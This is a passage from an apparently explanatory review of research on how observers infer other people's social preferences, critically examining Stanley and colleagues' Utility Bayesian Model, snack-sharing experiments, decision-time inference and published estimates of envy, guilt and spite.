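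Observers used only some of the information in the choosers' decision times. When the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to the times from the full game, its estimates of the choosers' preferred shares correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from choices. An ideal observer using this kind of model matched people well when they could see choices, but people were much less accurate than it was when they could see only times. In that condition, the simple learning model's predictions correlated with observers' final guesses at 0.47, compared with 0.10 for the ideal observer. The comparison favours the learning model somewhat, because the researchers fitted it to the observers' own answers. Still, the ideal observer has to track five unknown quantities about each chooser, and it seems unlikely that many people do that while judging whether a decision took longer than usual.

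Observers picked up which decisions a chooser found hard. When they predicted new choices, they took longer over decisions that had taken the chooser longer. After seeing a chooser's choices, decision times or both, they did this even when the chooser's preferences differed from their own.

How much a pause reveals about someone's preferences depends on what else might have caused it. Konovalov and Krajbich list the problem's complexity, the size of the stakes and how much practice the person has had as other influences. They also warn that in some decisions a long pause may mean careful reasoning instead of near-indifference. In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person has a higher threshold, so they decide more slowly at every strength of preference. Gates and colleagues found that people can allow for this when they know whether a decision-maker is being cautious or careless. Someone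 observing a stranger in a dictator game usually doesn't know this, so a slow refusal to share might mean that the person nearly shared or only that they read slowly.

### What the chooser knew about the other person

A chooser can also help or harm someone without knowing what that person wants. This rarely matters with money, because the chooser can safely assume that the recipient would like more. In *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) studied such choices using snacks. Person A takes two items from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and person B gets what is left. An observer then judges how much A cares about B.

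In the model, A chooses a division d to maximise

$$U(d) = w_A R_A(d) + w_B\,\mathbb{E}[R_B(d)]$$

where R is the enjoyment each person gets from their snacks and the w's are the weights that A puts on each person. The symbol 𝔼 means that A uses an average over what B might like, according to A's own beliefs. If A knows B's tastes, this is simply B's enjoyment. The model also assumes that a second snack of the same kind brings less enjoyment than the first. The softmax rule and Bayes' rule do the rest.

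Suppose each person gets 3 units of enjoyment from their favourite snack and 1 from the other. A second snack of the same kind gives half as much enjoyment as the first. Person A prefers brownies. Taking both brownies gives A 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 units, while taking one of each gives 3 + 1 = 4.

If A doesn't know what B likes, A should expect either snack to be worth 2 to B on average. Leaving two cupcakes is then worth 2 + 1 = 3 to B, and leaving one of each is worth 4. If A takes both brownies instead of one of each, A gains 0.5 and B loses an expected 1. A should therefore take one of each if A gives B's enjoyment more than half the weight of A's own.

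If A knows that B prefers cupcakes, leaving both cupcakes gives B 4.5 and leaving one of each gives B 4. Taking both brownies is now better for both people than taking one of each.

In the first experiment, 40 people rated how much A valued A's own preferences and B's. When A didn't know B's tastes, participants thought A cared about B after taking one of each snack, but not after taking both brownies. When A knew that B preferred cupcakes, these judgments reversed. The snacks were the same in both cases, and only A's knowledge differed.

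The reversal slightly overstates A's concern for B. A selfish person would also take both brownies, so that choice is not strong evidence that A cares about B. Under the softmax rule, someone who cares about B is only somewhat more likely to make that choice than someone who doesn't.

The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.89 over 24 situations. The first experiment's wording had presented A as deciding what to give B, so Davis and colleagues ran two more versions with 40 people each. In one, A worked the morning shift and took two snacks from a box in the office, leaving the rest for the afternoon worker. Participants had to infer the two workers' tastes from what each had bought on five visits to a bakery. In the other, A didn't know who would come next and had only a general idea of what colleagues liked.

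Davis and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones. The first leaves out the declining value of a second snack. The second uses only how much A gave up, and the third uses only how much B gained.

| Model | Correlation, morning shift | Correlation, unknown colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| No decline in enjoyment | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Only what A gave up | 0.58 | 0.41 |
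| Only what B gained | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Sacrifice alone is not enough to judge how considerate A is, because A can be considerate without giving anything up, as when A wants the brownies and B wants the cupcakes. The model also needs to assume declining enjoyment. Otherwise, if A doesn't know B's tastes, A would expect any two snacks to be worth the same to B, and A's choice could reveal nothing about concern for B. Davis and colleagues added this assumption after an early version of the model failed to reproduce a known finding, that people think it considerate to leave others a choice. So the model's success with that pattern is partly built in. It is more impressive that the model also succeeds when A knows B's tastes, where leaving a choice can look inconsiderate.

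In the last experiment, another 40 people instead judged whether A knew which food B preferred, after learning how much A cared about B and what A took from a box of burgers and vegetarian wraps. When a caring A who liked burgers took both burgers, participants concluded that A probably thought B preferred wraps. When a selfish A did the same, they thought A probably didn't know, since a selfish person would have taken the burgers anyway. When a caring A took one of each, they were unsure. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.91. The correlation fell to 0.56 without the assumption that people who care about someone are more likely to know what that person likes.

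In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what A knew or what A cared about, or gave them clear clues. In everyday life, people often have to guess both at once. For example, a roommate who finishes the milk may be selfish or may believe that nobody else drinks it.

The same division can therefore lead a careful observer to very different conclusions, depending on what the chooser had, how long they hesitated and what they knew. An observer can also reason well and still be unfair. Someone who wrongly believes that a giver has 100 dollars will infer a ratio of about 0.56 from a gift of 15 dollars, when the giver may have given away three quarters of their money.

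## Do people sort others into types or place them on a scale?

After watching someone make a few choices, an observer who sorts people into types might conclude that she is selfish. An observer who places people on a scale might conclude that she cares about other people's gains a third as much as her own, and revise that figure whenever she does something unexpected. The difference matters most when a "selfish" person does something generous. The observer who thinks in types has to dismiss the act or move her to another category, while the one who uses a scale can raise the figure slightly.

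The earlier example used four types of chooser, mainly because four rows are easy to follow. Stanley and colleagues built the Utility Bayesian Model, which uses a scale instead, and tested whether types or a scale better predicts what real observers expect.

### How the Utility Bayesian Model works

The simplest version describes each possible chooser by two weights, a self-interest weight on their own points and an altruism weight on the recipient's. Each weight can take 21 values from −1 to 1, which gives a grid of 21 × 21 = 441 possible choosers. The model then goes through three steps:

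1. It gives each of the 441 choosers a starting probability from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The centre of the curve is the observer's guess about a typical stranger, and its width is how unsure the observer is.
2. When a new game comes up, the softmax rule gives the chance that each possible chooser would take each option. Averaging these chances, with more weight on the more probable choosers, gives a prediction.
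3. Once the real chooser has chosen, the model updates all 441 probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses the result as the prior for the same person's next choice.

To show the arithmetic on a smaller grid, suppose the observer knows that the self-interest weight is 1 and considers only five altruism weights. The prior is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the temperature is 1. The chooser then gives up 2 points to give the recipient 4 more.

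| Altruism weight | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Chance of this choice | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Posterior | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The observer would have put the chance of this sacrifice at 22% before seeing the choice, and would put it at 49% if the same game came up again. The observer's average estimate of the altruism weight has risen from 0 to 0.48. With a prior half as wide, it would have risen only to 0.17, because an observer who starts out more confident learns less from one choice.

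An observer who believed in only two types, with weights of 1 and −1, would react much more strongly. If this observer initially thought both types equally likely, seeing one sacrifice would make them 99.7% sure that the person was the good type and 88% sure that the person would make the same sacrifice next time.

The full model can also include envy, guilt and other parameters, but a grid of seven parameters with 21 values each would have about 1.8 billion combinations, too many to manage. For these larger versions, Stanley and colleagues use a particle filter, which uses a weighted sample of the combinations. In their tests, its results correlated with those of the full grid at more than 0.99.

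The researchers first checked the model on 945 simulated pairs of one chooser and one observer. The choosers differed in altruism and in how randomly they chose, and the observers differed in their priors and in how random they assumed the choices were. Over 25 games, the correlation between the observers' estimates and the choosers' true altruism rose to 0.886. This confirms that the method can recover a preference from noisy choices, but it provides no evidence about people, because the simulated choosers followed the formula that the simulated observers assumed.

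### Four programmed choosers

To find out how people update their beliefs, the researchers needed choosers whose preferences they knew, so they programmed four with the same weights as the four types in the earlier example. The "utilitarian" chooser is the altruist in that example, and the "masochistic" chooser is the self-denier.

Eighty-three undergraduates each made 160 predictions. On each trial, a participant watched one of the four choosers pick between two options, then predicted what the same chooser would do in another game, usually with different payoffs. The payoffs appeared as dots, and each chooser had its own icon. Participants never learned whether their predictions were right, because the researchers wanted to see what people would assume without training.

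There were only four different choices, ignoring which side each option appeared on. The table shows who would accept each deal, where (+2, −4) means the chooser gains 2 points and the recipient loses 4.

| Chooser | Weights (self, other) | (+2, +4) | (+4, +2) | (+4, −2) | (+2, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selfish | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
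| Competitive | (1, −1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masochistic | (−1, 0) | No | No | No | No |

An observer can identify only the masochist from the two middle deals, but can identify all four types from the first and last deals together if they know that no other types exist. This should have been a good setting for thinking in types, since there were only four and the choosers, unlike real people, never made mistakes.

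### How the seven models scored

Stanley and colleagues compared their model with six others. They scored each model by its total negative log-likelihood over all the participants' predictions, where lower is better.

Three of the rival models sort choosers into types. "Good versus Evil" has two types, one with a positive altruism weight and one with a negative weight. "Canonical SVO" uses the categories of social value orientation, such as altruistic, selfish and competitive. "Perfect Oracle" starts with the four true types and their frequencies. The other three are a model whose prior never changes, one that uses only the most recent choice, and a baseline meant to represent chance.

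| Model | Score | Typical probability given to a participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 | 65% |
| No Learning (fixed prior) | 10,684 | 45% |
| No Memory (last choice only) | 12,058 | 40% |
| Stochastic (chance) | 13,272 | 37% |
| Good versus Evil | 14,640 | 33% |
| Canonical SVO | 16,905 | 28% |
| Perfect Oracle | 17,381 | 27% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, shows each score divided by the number of predictions (83 × 160 = 13,280) and converted back into a probability. This is a geometric mean, so it falls sharply when a model makes a confident prediction that is wrong.

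The column shows a problem with the comparison, because the score of 13,272 that Stanley and colleagues report for chance is far worse than a fair coin's. A coin gives each answer a 50% chance, so it would score 13,280 × ln 2, or about 9,205. Their figure is almost exactly 1 per prediction, which is what a model would score if it drew a new probability at random between 0 and 1 each time. Such a model does worse than a coin because it is often confident for no reason.

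All six rivals therefore do worse than guessing, so beating them is a weak test. The No Learning score is especially odd because, with both weights fixed at 0, that model would give every answer a 50% chance and match guessing. A successful search for its best settings should never have ended at 10,684. Something besides the lack of learning must have hurt its score, perhaps the fitting procedure.

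The Utility Bayesian Model clearly predicts participants' answers better than a coin flip. Its score is about 37% lower than the coin flip's, where a 100% reduction would mean predicting every answer with certainty. The model therefore captures a good deal of what participants were doing, though much less than the reported gap from chance suggests.

Perfect Oracle came last even though its beliefs about the choosers were correct. The score measures how well a model matches the participants, who had no way of knowing that there were exactly four types. An observer who did know could identify a chooser after two well-chosen games and be nearly certain from then on. When a participant gives an answer to which the model had assigned a 1% chance, that answer alone adds 4.6 to the score, more than six times what the coin adds. The result shows that participants did not know the four types in advance,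 but they could still have been using types of their own.

### Were the types given a fair chance?

The three named type models were also at a disadvantage because they used the same priors for everyone, while the Utility Bayesian Model had a prior and a temperature fitted to each participant's answers. Those fitted values can account for one participant expecting the worst of strangers and another answering partly at random.

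Stanley and colleagues then tested more than 15,000 type-based models. The best scored about 8,470, which is only about 8% lower (better) than the score for a coin flip. The search largely answers the objection that the researchers had picked bad categories. It also gave the type-based approach some of the benefit of fitting, since they chose the best model using the same data. The continuous model benefited more from fitting, because a single set of types had to serve all 83 people.

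The extra fitting probably can't account for the whole gap. The two-weight model needs about five numbers per participant (two centres and two widths for the prior, and a temperature). The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for penalising flexible models, would add about 2.5 points to the score for each number, or roughly 1,050 points for all 83 people. That would raise the winner's score to about 6,860, still well below 8,470. This allowance is rough and does not come from the paper. A better test would give each participant their own prior over the types and compare the models on predictions not used in the fitting.

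It's also debatable whether the winning model counts as continuous, because its grid of 441 possible choosers is strictly a set of 441 types. Stanley and colleagues describe the difference between types and scales as one of resolution. An earlier version of their paper reports similar results with a 5 × 5 grid, which they took as a sign that the comparison was fair. But if 25 points do about as well as 441, a fine grid can't be the main reason for the model's success, and the fitted priors are a more likely one. The evidence is against observers who recognise a few fixed types and all start from the same expectations, but it doesn't show that people make very fine distinctions.

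The payoffs in this experiment could not have shown that anyway. If choosers make no mistakes, each of the four deals in the table divides the possible pairs of weights into those that lead a chooser to accept and those that lead a chooser to refuse. Together the deals divide the pairs into eight groups, and everyone in a group makes the same choices. The utilitarian's group, for example, includes everyone with a positive self-interest weight and an altruism weight between half and twice as large. An observer who placed the utilitarian at exactly (1, 1) would make the same predictions as one who recognised only eight types.

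Participants also had to answer A or B and could not say how sure they were, so gradual belief could show only in how their answers changed over the trials and how often they were inconsistent. A person who thinks in types but sometimes loses concentration would also be inconsistent, and a model with a flexible prior and temperature could fit those answers fairly well. Asking participants for a probability, as Quillien and colleagues did in their study of welfare trade-off ratios, would make gradual belief easier to tell apart from lapses in concentration. More varied payoffs would also help. Stanley and colleagues used all 625 possible games in their second experiment, with human choosers, but they compared types and scales only on data from the first.

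### Why people might still use types

Types can be useful when there is little evidence. Suppose a chooser accepts (+2, +4) and refuses (+2, −4). An observer who recognises only the four programmed types can identify this chooser as the utilitarian. An observer who places each weight on a scale from −1 to 1 learns only that the altruism weight is positive and more than half the size of the self-interest weight, which could be positive or negative. That leaves 37.5% of all possible combinations of weights. Someone who will meet a stranger only once may prefer a quick answer that is roughly right, despite the risk that the stranger fits none of the types.

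Sorting people into types also takes less effort. People probably don't keep track of 441 probabilities for each acquaintance. Stanley and colleagues present the model as a description of the problem people have to solve, and do not claim that the brain tracks all these probabilities. They suggest that people summarise what they have learned about someone as a judgment of character, because working out every consequence of dealing with that person would be too hard. A label such as "good" or "selfish" is one such summary. People could update their beliefs gradually while watching someone but remember only the label a month later, and a single-session experiment would miss this.

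Research with a wider range of games suggests that observers do simplify, though perhaps by limiting the number of motives they consider. Van Baar (2021) reports four studies in which 501 people predicted other players' decisions in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players choose in these games, so caution can matter as much as generosity. Participants predicted well by inferring motives, such as greed and risk aversion, that stayed the same from game to game. Those who considered more motives made better predictions but took longer.

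Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, gave a version of this task to 127 Dutch people aged 10 to 20. Each participant predicted 16 decisions by each of four programmed players. One player was greedy, one was risk-averse, and the other two followed the reverse of those rules, so they behaved consistently but unlike ordinary people. Participants were right 74.5% of the time about the first two players but only 42.4% about the reversed ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so they must have kept expecting familiar motives even when the evidence contradicted them.

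The researchers then compared models of how participants had made their predictions, using a score that penalises complexity and is better when lower.

| What the model learns about a player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each game separately | 86.0 |
| Behaviour in each type of game | 44.4 |
| Four possible motives | 35.3 |
| A personal selection from the four motives | 23.9 |

The four motives were greed, risk aversion, cooperativeness and a preference for the highest average payoff. The best-fitting model most often included two of them. Older participants were less likely to rely on just one. Greed was in the best-fitting model for 45% of the adolescents, compared with 87% of the adults in the earlier research.

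The advantage of the personal selection is less certain than it appears from the scores, because the researchers could choose the best selection for each participant and the penalty does not account for that flexibility. Without the penalty, the smaller selection fitted better for 67 people and the full set of four motives fitted better for 59. The advantage of motives over separate games is much more certain, because the model with all four motives did better than the model without any for 122 of the 127 participants.

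Vigil-Escalera and colleagues did not test a model with continuous weights, so their results can't settle whether people use types or a scale. In their model, the observer has a short list of motives and gradually learns how well each one predicts a given player, which is different from sorting players into types like "Good" and "Evil". People could similarly use a few separate scales, such as one for how much someone cares about their own gains and another for how much they care about other people's. *The Morality Game*, a conference poster by Stanley, Bian and Zhang (2022), describes observers' judgments of character in much this way, with a third scale for concern about gaps between people. Observers would then simplify mainly by using few scales, and one who had never thought of the third would still have trouble understanding someone who turned down extra points for both players to avoid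 falling behind.

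## How selfish, generous and envious are people, and what do observers expect?

In the first experiment by Stanley and colleagues, the choosers were computer programs. In the second, 73 undergraduates played with one another online in groups of four to eight, which let the researchers estimate what real choosers care about and compare it with what observers expect.

Participants switched between choosing and predicting, met partners they could recognise, and faced random payoffs from 1 to 5. In each round, the observer was also the recipient. Both players had eight seconds to respond, and the chooser never saw the prediction. A thermometer on the screen showed how likely the two were to meet again. Participants received course credit for taking part, and their points were worth no money.

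### The formula that fitted best

The 526 formulas compared differ in which of 17 settings are turned on, such as whether the chooser cares about the recipient's payoff, whether envy and guilt have separate weights, and whether large amounts matter disproportionately more. Stanley and colleagues fitted every formula to the participants' choices and predictions. To keep the computation manageable, they assumed at this stage that observers' beliefs never changed.

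They ranked the formulas by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to twice the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and researchers usually regard a gap of more than 10 points as decisive. The winner was 17 points ahead of the best nine-parameter formula. If A is the split under consideration and B is the alternative, it gives A the utility

$$U(A) = s\,(x_A - x_B)^{\gamma_1} + a\,(y_A - y_B)^{\gamma_2} - \alpha \max(y_A - x_A, 0)^{\gamma_3} - \beta \max(x_A - y_A, 0)^{\gamma_3}$$

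As before, s, a, α and β are the weights for own payoff, altruism, envy and guilt. The three exponents, written γ (gamma), bring the total to seven parameters. With an exponent of 1.38, for example, a gap of 4 points is about 2.6 times as bad as a gap of 2.

The first two terms compare A with B, so an extra point in A counts twice, once for A and once against B. A gap counts only in the option where it occurs.

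None of the classic formulas came close to winning.

| Formula | Rank out of 526 | BIC points behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 255 | 1,847 |
| Charness and Rabin | 268 | 1,934 |
| Two weights (social value orientation) | 273 | 1,951 |
| Fehr and Schmidt | 292 | 2,118 |
| Engelmann and Strobel | 338 | 2,441 |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | 454 | 3,136 |

Something went wrong in the fitting, so the six formulas' poor ranks may be misleading. The best one-parameter formula finished 1,444 points behind the winner, ahead of all six. It is the chooser's own payoff raised to a power, and it ignores the recipient. Andreoni and Miller's formula, in the form that Stanley and colleagues tested, turns into this selfish formula when the weight on the recipient is zero, apart from a factor of two that a lower temperature would cancel out. If the search for its best settings had succeeded,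 it would have fit at least as well as the selfish formula, and the penalty for its extra parameter is only about 9 points. Yet it finished about 400 points behind the selfish formula. Perhaps the limits on the temperature were too tight, or the search stopped too early.

Stanley and colleagues also put Charness and Rabin's formula at a disadvantage by keeping its weights between 0 and 1. This range excludes the competitive and equality-seeking people whom Charness and Rabin had deliberately allowed for. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against the older theories.

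Comparisons between formulas that differ in only one setting are more informative. Adding exponents improved the BIC by 1,303 points on average, separate weights for envy and guilt improved it by 473, and an altruism term by 448. The figure for exponents may be too high if there was a problem with the temperature, because a large exponent also makes choices more predictable.

### Does each person need seven parameters?

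The BIC's penalty is the number of parameters multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of responses. There were about 6,880 responses, so each parameter costs about 8.84 points. Stanley and colleagues counted seven parameters for the winning formula, which gives

$$7 \times 8.84 + 2 \times 2{,}525.57 \approx 5{,}113$$

But they fitted a separate set of seven to each of the 73 participants. That makes 511 fitted numbers, and counting all of them gives

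$$511 \times 8.84 + 2 \times 2{,}525.57 \approx 9{,}567$$

The table repeats this for the best formula of each size. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is milder, with a penalty of only 2 points per parameter. The last two columns are not from the paper.

| Parameters per person | Negative log-likelihood | Published BIC | BIC with 73 sets | AIC with 73 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,274 | 6,557 | 7,193 | 6,694 |
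| 2 | 2,932 | 5,882 | **7,154** | 6,156 |
| 3 | 2,764 | 5,555 | 7,464 | 5,967 |
| 4 | 2,657 | 5,350 | 7,895 | **5,899** |
| 5 | 2,628 | 5,301 | 8,482 | 5,987 |
| 6 | 2,597 | 5,248 | 9,065 | 6,071 |
| 7 | 2,526 | **5,113** | 9,567 | 6,073 |

When all 73 sets are counted, a formula with two parameters per person scores best on the BIC and one with four scores best on the AIC. The two-parameter formula has an altruism weight and one exponent. The four-parameter formula adds a weight on the chooser's own payoff and a single parameter for disliking any payoff gap, so it can't distinguish envy from guilt.

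The best number of parameters depends on how strict the penalty for extra parameters should be, but it isn't seven under any of the counts considered here. Each participant's parameters describe only about 94 responses, and using 94 instead of 6,880 in the BIC gives two and three parameters almost the same score. But Stanley and colleagues fitted choices and predictions separately, so the real number of sets of parameters may be 146, which would favour even simpler formulas.

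Stanley and colleagues can answer this objection because they tested their method on simulated data. They created 73 artificial participants who followed the winning seven-parameter formula, with parameter values taken from the real participants, and reran the whole comparison. With more than 76 games per participant, the comparison always ranked that formula first. So if people do follow it, the method should find it.

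The more worrying possibility is that people follow a simpler formula and a complicated one wins anyway because the penalty for complexity is weak. Stanley and colleagues tried other true formulas too, but they concentrated on whether the method picks the winning formula when that formula is true, which can't rule this out. The method's rejection of the nine-parameter formula doesn't show that the penalty is strong enough. That formula only adds separate weights for getting less than in the other option, and when there are two options these have the same effect as changing the ordinary weights. Its negative log-likelihood was almost identical to the winner's (2,525.24 against 2,525.57), so it had no real advantage for the penalty to offset.

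Two further tests would help. The researchers could simulate people who follow the two-, three- and four-parameter formulas and count how often the seven-parameter one comes out best. They could also fit each formula to some of a participant's responses and check how well it predicts the rest.

### What choosers cared about and what observers expected

The next table gives the average parameters for choosers and for observers' starting beliefs. The last column shows how well the method recovered individual choosers' parameters in a simulation, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

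| Parameter | Choosers | Observers' starting beliefs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (s) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Altruism (a) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Envy (α) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Exponent on own payoff | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| Exponent on recipient's payoff | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Exponent on gaps | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 1.96 | not given |

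The recovery figures probably overstate how accurately real people's parameters can be recovered. The artificial choosers' parameters were spread evenly over the whole permitted range, and choosers are easier to rank correctly when they differ a lot.

Observers appear to have misjudged choosers badly. They expected choosers to dislike having less than the other person and not to mind having more, but choosers showed the opposite pattern. Observers also expected three times as much altruism as choosers had.

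However, much of this difference may not be real, because different parameters can produce the same choices. If the exponents in the winning formula are all 1, lowering the weights on one's own payoff by 0.1 and guilt by 0.2, while raising those on altruism by 0.1 and envy by 0.2, changes no choice in any game. Making these changes to the choosers' average weights gives 0.58 for own payoff, 0.15 for altruism, 0.22 for envy and 0.06 for guilt, which are close to what observers expected.

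Fehr and Schmidt's formula allows a fairer comparison of the two groups because it sets altruism to zero, which avoids the ambiguity. If we ignore the exponents and rescale the weights, the average chooser has a guilt parameter of 0.24 and an envy parameter of −0.05, while the average observer's beliefs correspond to 0.22 and −0.08. On this measure, observers' expectations closely matched choosers' preferences. A negative envy parameter means that the chooser still slightly prefers the recipient to gain when the recipient is already ahead.

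The exponents matter more when the gaps are large. With them included, a chooser with the average parameters would take (5, 1) over (3, 3) about 61% of the time, while an observer with average beliefs would expect 69%. The observer's figure would be 83% at the choosers' temperature, but the observers' higher temperature pulls it towards 50%. Observers may therefore underestimate how much people dislike being far ahead, although this conclusion depends on the exponents, and two of the three are the parameters the method recovers worst.

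Observers also disagreed considerably about how altruistic choosers were, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of their expected altruism weights was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for choosers' actual weights. Some of that extra spread must be noise, because predictions are a less direct measure of observers' beliefs than choices are of choosers' preferences.

### Nine to one, or three to one?

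Stanley and colleagues conclude that most people are kind but value their own payoff about nine times as much as the other person's. They calculated this ratio from only 30 of the 73 choosers, because they left out everyone with a negative weight on either payoff. For each of the 30, they divided the weight on the chooser's own payoff by the weight on the other person's payoff, and the average was 8.97.

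An average of ratios can be very misleading when some people's altruism weights are close to zero. Suppose two people each put a weight of 1 on their own payoff, and their altruism weights are 0.5 and 0.02. Their ratios of own-payoff weight to altruism weight are 2 and 50, and the average, 26, is far from both.

Stanley and colleagues also report that the same 30 people's weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined. That implies a ratio of about three to one, and the first version of their paper gave 3.05. Dividing the average weights for all 73 people instead gives a ratio of about fourteen to one.

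None of these figures measures how much choosers would give up for a recipient, because guilt also makes people help. If we include guilt and envy but ignore the exponents, the average chooser values their own points about three times as much as the recipient's when ahead, and about 17 times as much when behind. Stanley and colleagues also warn that their nine-to-one ratio depends on who is ahead.

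The evidence that the typical chooser values a stranger's payoff for its own sake is also weaker than the researchers suggest. The 30 people all have positive altruism weights because the researchers left out those who didn't. Across all 73 people, the average weight is 0.05, only about one and a half standard errors above zero. But the researchers' simulations suggest that their method underestimates altruism by 0.18 standard deviations, which is also about 0.05, so the true average could be about twice the published one.

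### Is guilt really stronger than envy?

Stanley and colleagues found that about 68% of choosers had a guilt parameter larger than their envy parameter. They say this reverses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

Stanley and colleagues checked the result with two simple formulas that had no exponents. One had an envy parameter of 0.75 and a guilt parameter of 0.25, and the other reversed these values. They tested how well each formula fitted participants' choices, using many different weights for the two payoffs. The formula with more guilt fitted better when the weight on the chooser's own payoff was high and altruism was low, and the formula with more envy fitted better in the opposite case. They take this as confirmation because their participants put a high weight on their own payoff and had low altruism.

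Those weights came from the same model that the check was meant to test. Without exponents, the two formulas can predict identical choices. For example, someone with an own weight of 0.2, altruism of 0.5 and more envy than guilt behaves exactly like someone with an own weight of 0.7, no altruism and more guilt than envy. The check therefore mostly shows that the answer depends on the other two weights.

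They also suggest that earlier studies overestimated envy because their formulas had no altruism term. Omitting that term should instead make anyone with a positive altruism weight look less envious when they are behind and more guilty when they are ahead.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collected 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters, envy and guilt, from 40 articles. The weighted average was higher for envy (0.47) than for guilt (0.33), which is consistent with Fehr and Schmidt, but guilt was at least as strong as envy in 83 of the 140 cases where researchers had estimated both.

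The type of game explains much of the disagreement. The table separates games in which other players also affect the outcome, such as the ultimatum game, from tasks in which one person decides alone. The first row is the average of the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, and the last two rows are the converted figures above.

| Source | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population | 0.85 | 0.32 |
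| Nunnari and Pozzi, games with other players (median) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, one person decides (median) | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Stanley and colleagues, choosers | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Stanley and colleagues, observers' beliefs | −0.08 | 0.22 |

The choosers' estimates are very close to the median for earlier tasks of the same kind. In those earlier estimates, guilt was also higher on average (0.31) than envy (0.12). Nunnari and Pozzi think envy estimates are probably higher in games with other players because Fehr and Schmidt's formula counts punishing a stingy offer as envy, which fits Charness and Rabin's results.

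Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had published their results selectively. When they adjusted for this anyway, the averages became 0.34 for envy and 0.40 for guilt, so it is uncertain which is larger overall.

When one person decides alone, being ahead therefore usually seems to affect the choice more than being behind does. Stanley and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they do not overturn earlier work or show that guilt is the motive. Stanley and colleagues suggest that "conditional altruism", a willingness to help someone who has less, may be a better name for the motive.

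### Do choosers come in types?

An average can also be misleading if a population contains a few distinct groups. Economists look for such groups with a "finite-mixture" model, which estimates several sets of parameters and the share of people each set describes, all at once.

Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk used this method in 2019 and found three types. Nunnari and Pozzi give the results of one of their analyses as envy parameters:

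| Share of people | Envy parameter | What it means when the chooser is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | −0.159 | Would give up 1 point to give the recipient about 5 |
| 47.4% | −0.065 | Would give up 1 point to give the recipient about 14 |
| 12.1% | 0.437 | Would give up 1 point to take about 3 from the recipient |

The average envy parameter is −0.04, which is close to indifference toward a richer recipient. This roughly describes the middle group, but not the 12% who would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff. An observer who expects every stranger to be average would be surprised by someone in that 12%.

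The table covers only what people do when they are behind. *Social Preferences*, a review of the wider literature (Fehr and Charness, 2025), concludes that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind, and only a minority are purely self-interested. That is compatible with Stanley and colleagues' high average weight on one's own payoff, because a person can care much more about themselves than about a stranger without being indifferent to the stranger.

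Stanley and colleagues looked for types differently, by testing whether different people need different formulas. A second formula fitted 37 of the 73 participants better than the overall winner did, but the improvement was small. The winner alone achieved 95.4% of the improvement over chance that was possible if every participant had their own best formula, compared with 98.1% for two formulas and 99.5% for five. Common rules for deciding when to stop adding formulas gave answers of three, four, five or eight, so the data don't support any particular number of groups. Most differences between people were in the sizes of their weights, which can vary gradually.

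### How many people are spiteful?

Stanley and colleagues report that a third of choosers had a negative altruism weight. They interpret this as spite or sadism and say that such malice is not rare. They also report that about 11% of choosers (8 people) had a negative weight on their own payoff.

The figure of a third can't be exact, because 73 people don't divide evenly into thirds. Earlier versions of the paper give 27% in one place and 50.68%, or 37 people, in another. The calculation of the nine-to-one ratio supports the higher figure. It excluded 43 people for having a negative weight on either payoff, and at most 8 of them could have been excluded for the weight on their own payoff. The remaining people, at least 35 or 48% of choosers, must have had a negative altruism weight, unless the calculation also excluded people whose weight was zero.

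The percentage is likely to be unstable because so many people are close to zero. Someone who doesn't care about the recipient has a true weight of zero, and random error will make their estimate negative about half the time. The method also tends to underestimate altruism, which makes more estimates falsely negative. A few participants may have misread the screen or answered carelessly, since they had eight seconds and no money at stake, although the study included attention checks. Careless answers could also explain some of the apparent masochists.

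Even a truly negative altruism weight does not always make a person harm others. Suppose someone has an altruism weight of −0.1 and a guilt parameter of 0.3, ignoring the exponents. When this person is ahead, an extra point for the recipient lowers their utility by 0.2 through the altruism term, which counts twice, but raises it by 0.3 through guilt. They will therefore help a poorer recipient if doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff. Once the recipient is ahead, they would rather the recipient got less. Few people would call this sadism, since someone who seeks equality behaves the same way.

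The setting could also produce spite that a one-off game would not. A participant might take points from someone who had been mean to them in an earlier round, or try to make a partner treat them better the next time they met. The formula doesn't account for earlier rounds, so both would count as a general dislike of other people's gains. Stanley and colleagues accept that strategy may explain some of the spite, but they think the prospect of meeting again probably also made many choosers more cooperative. The net effect could therefore be more spite or less.

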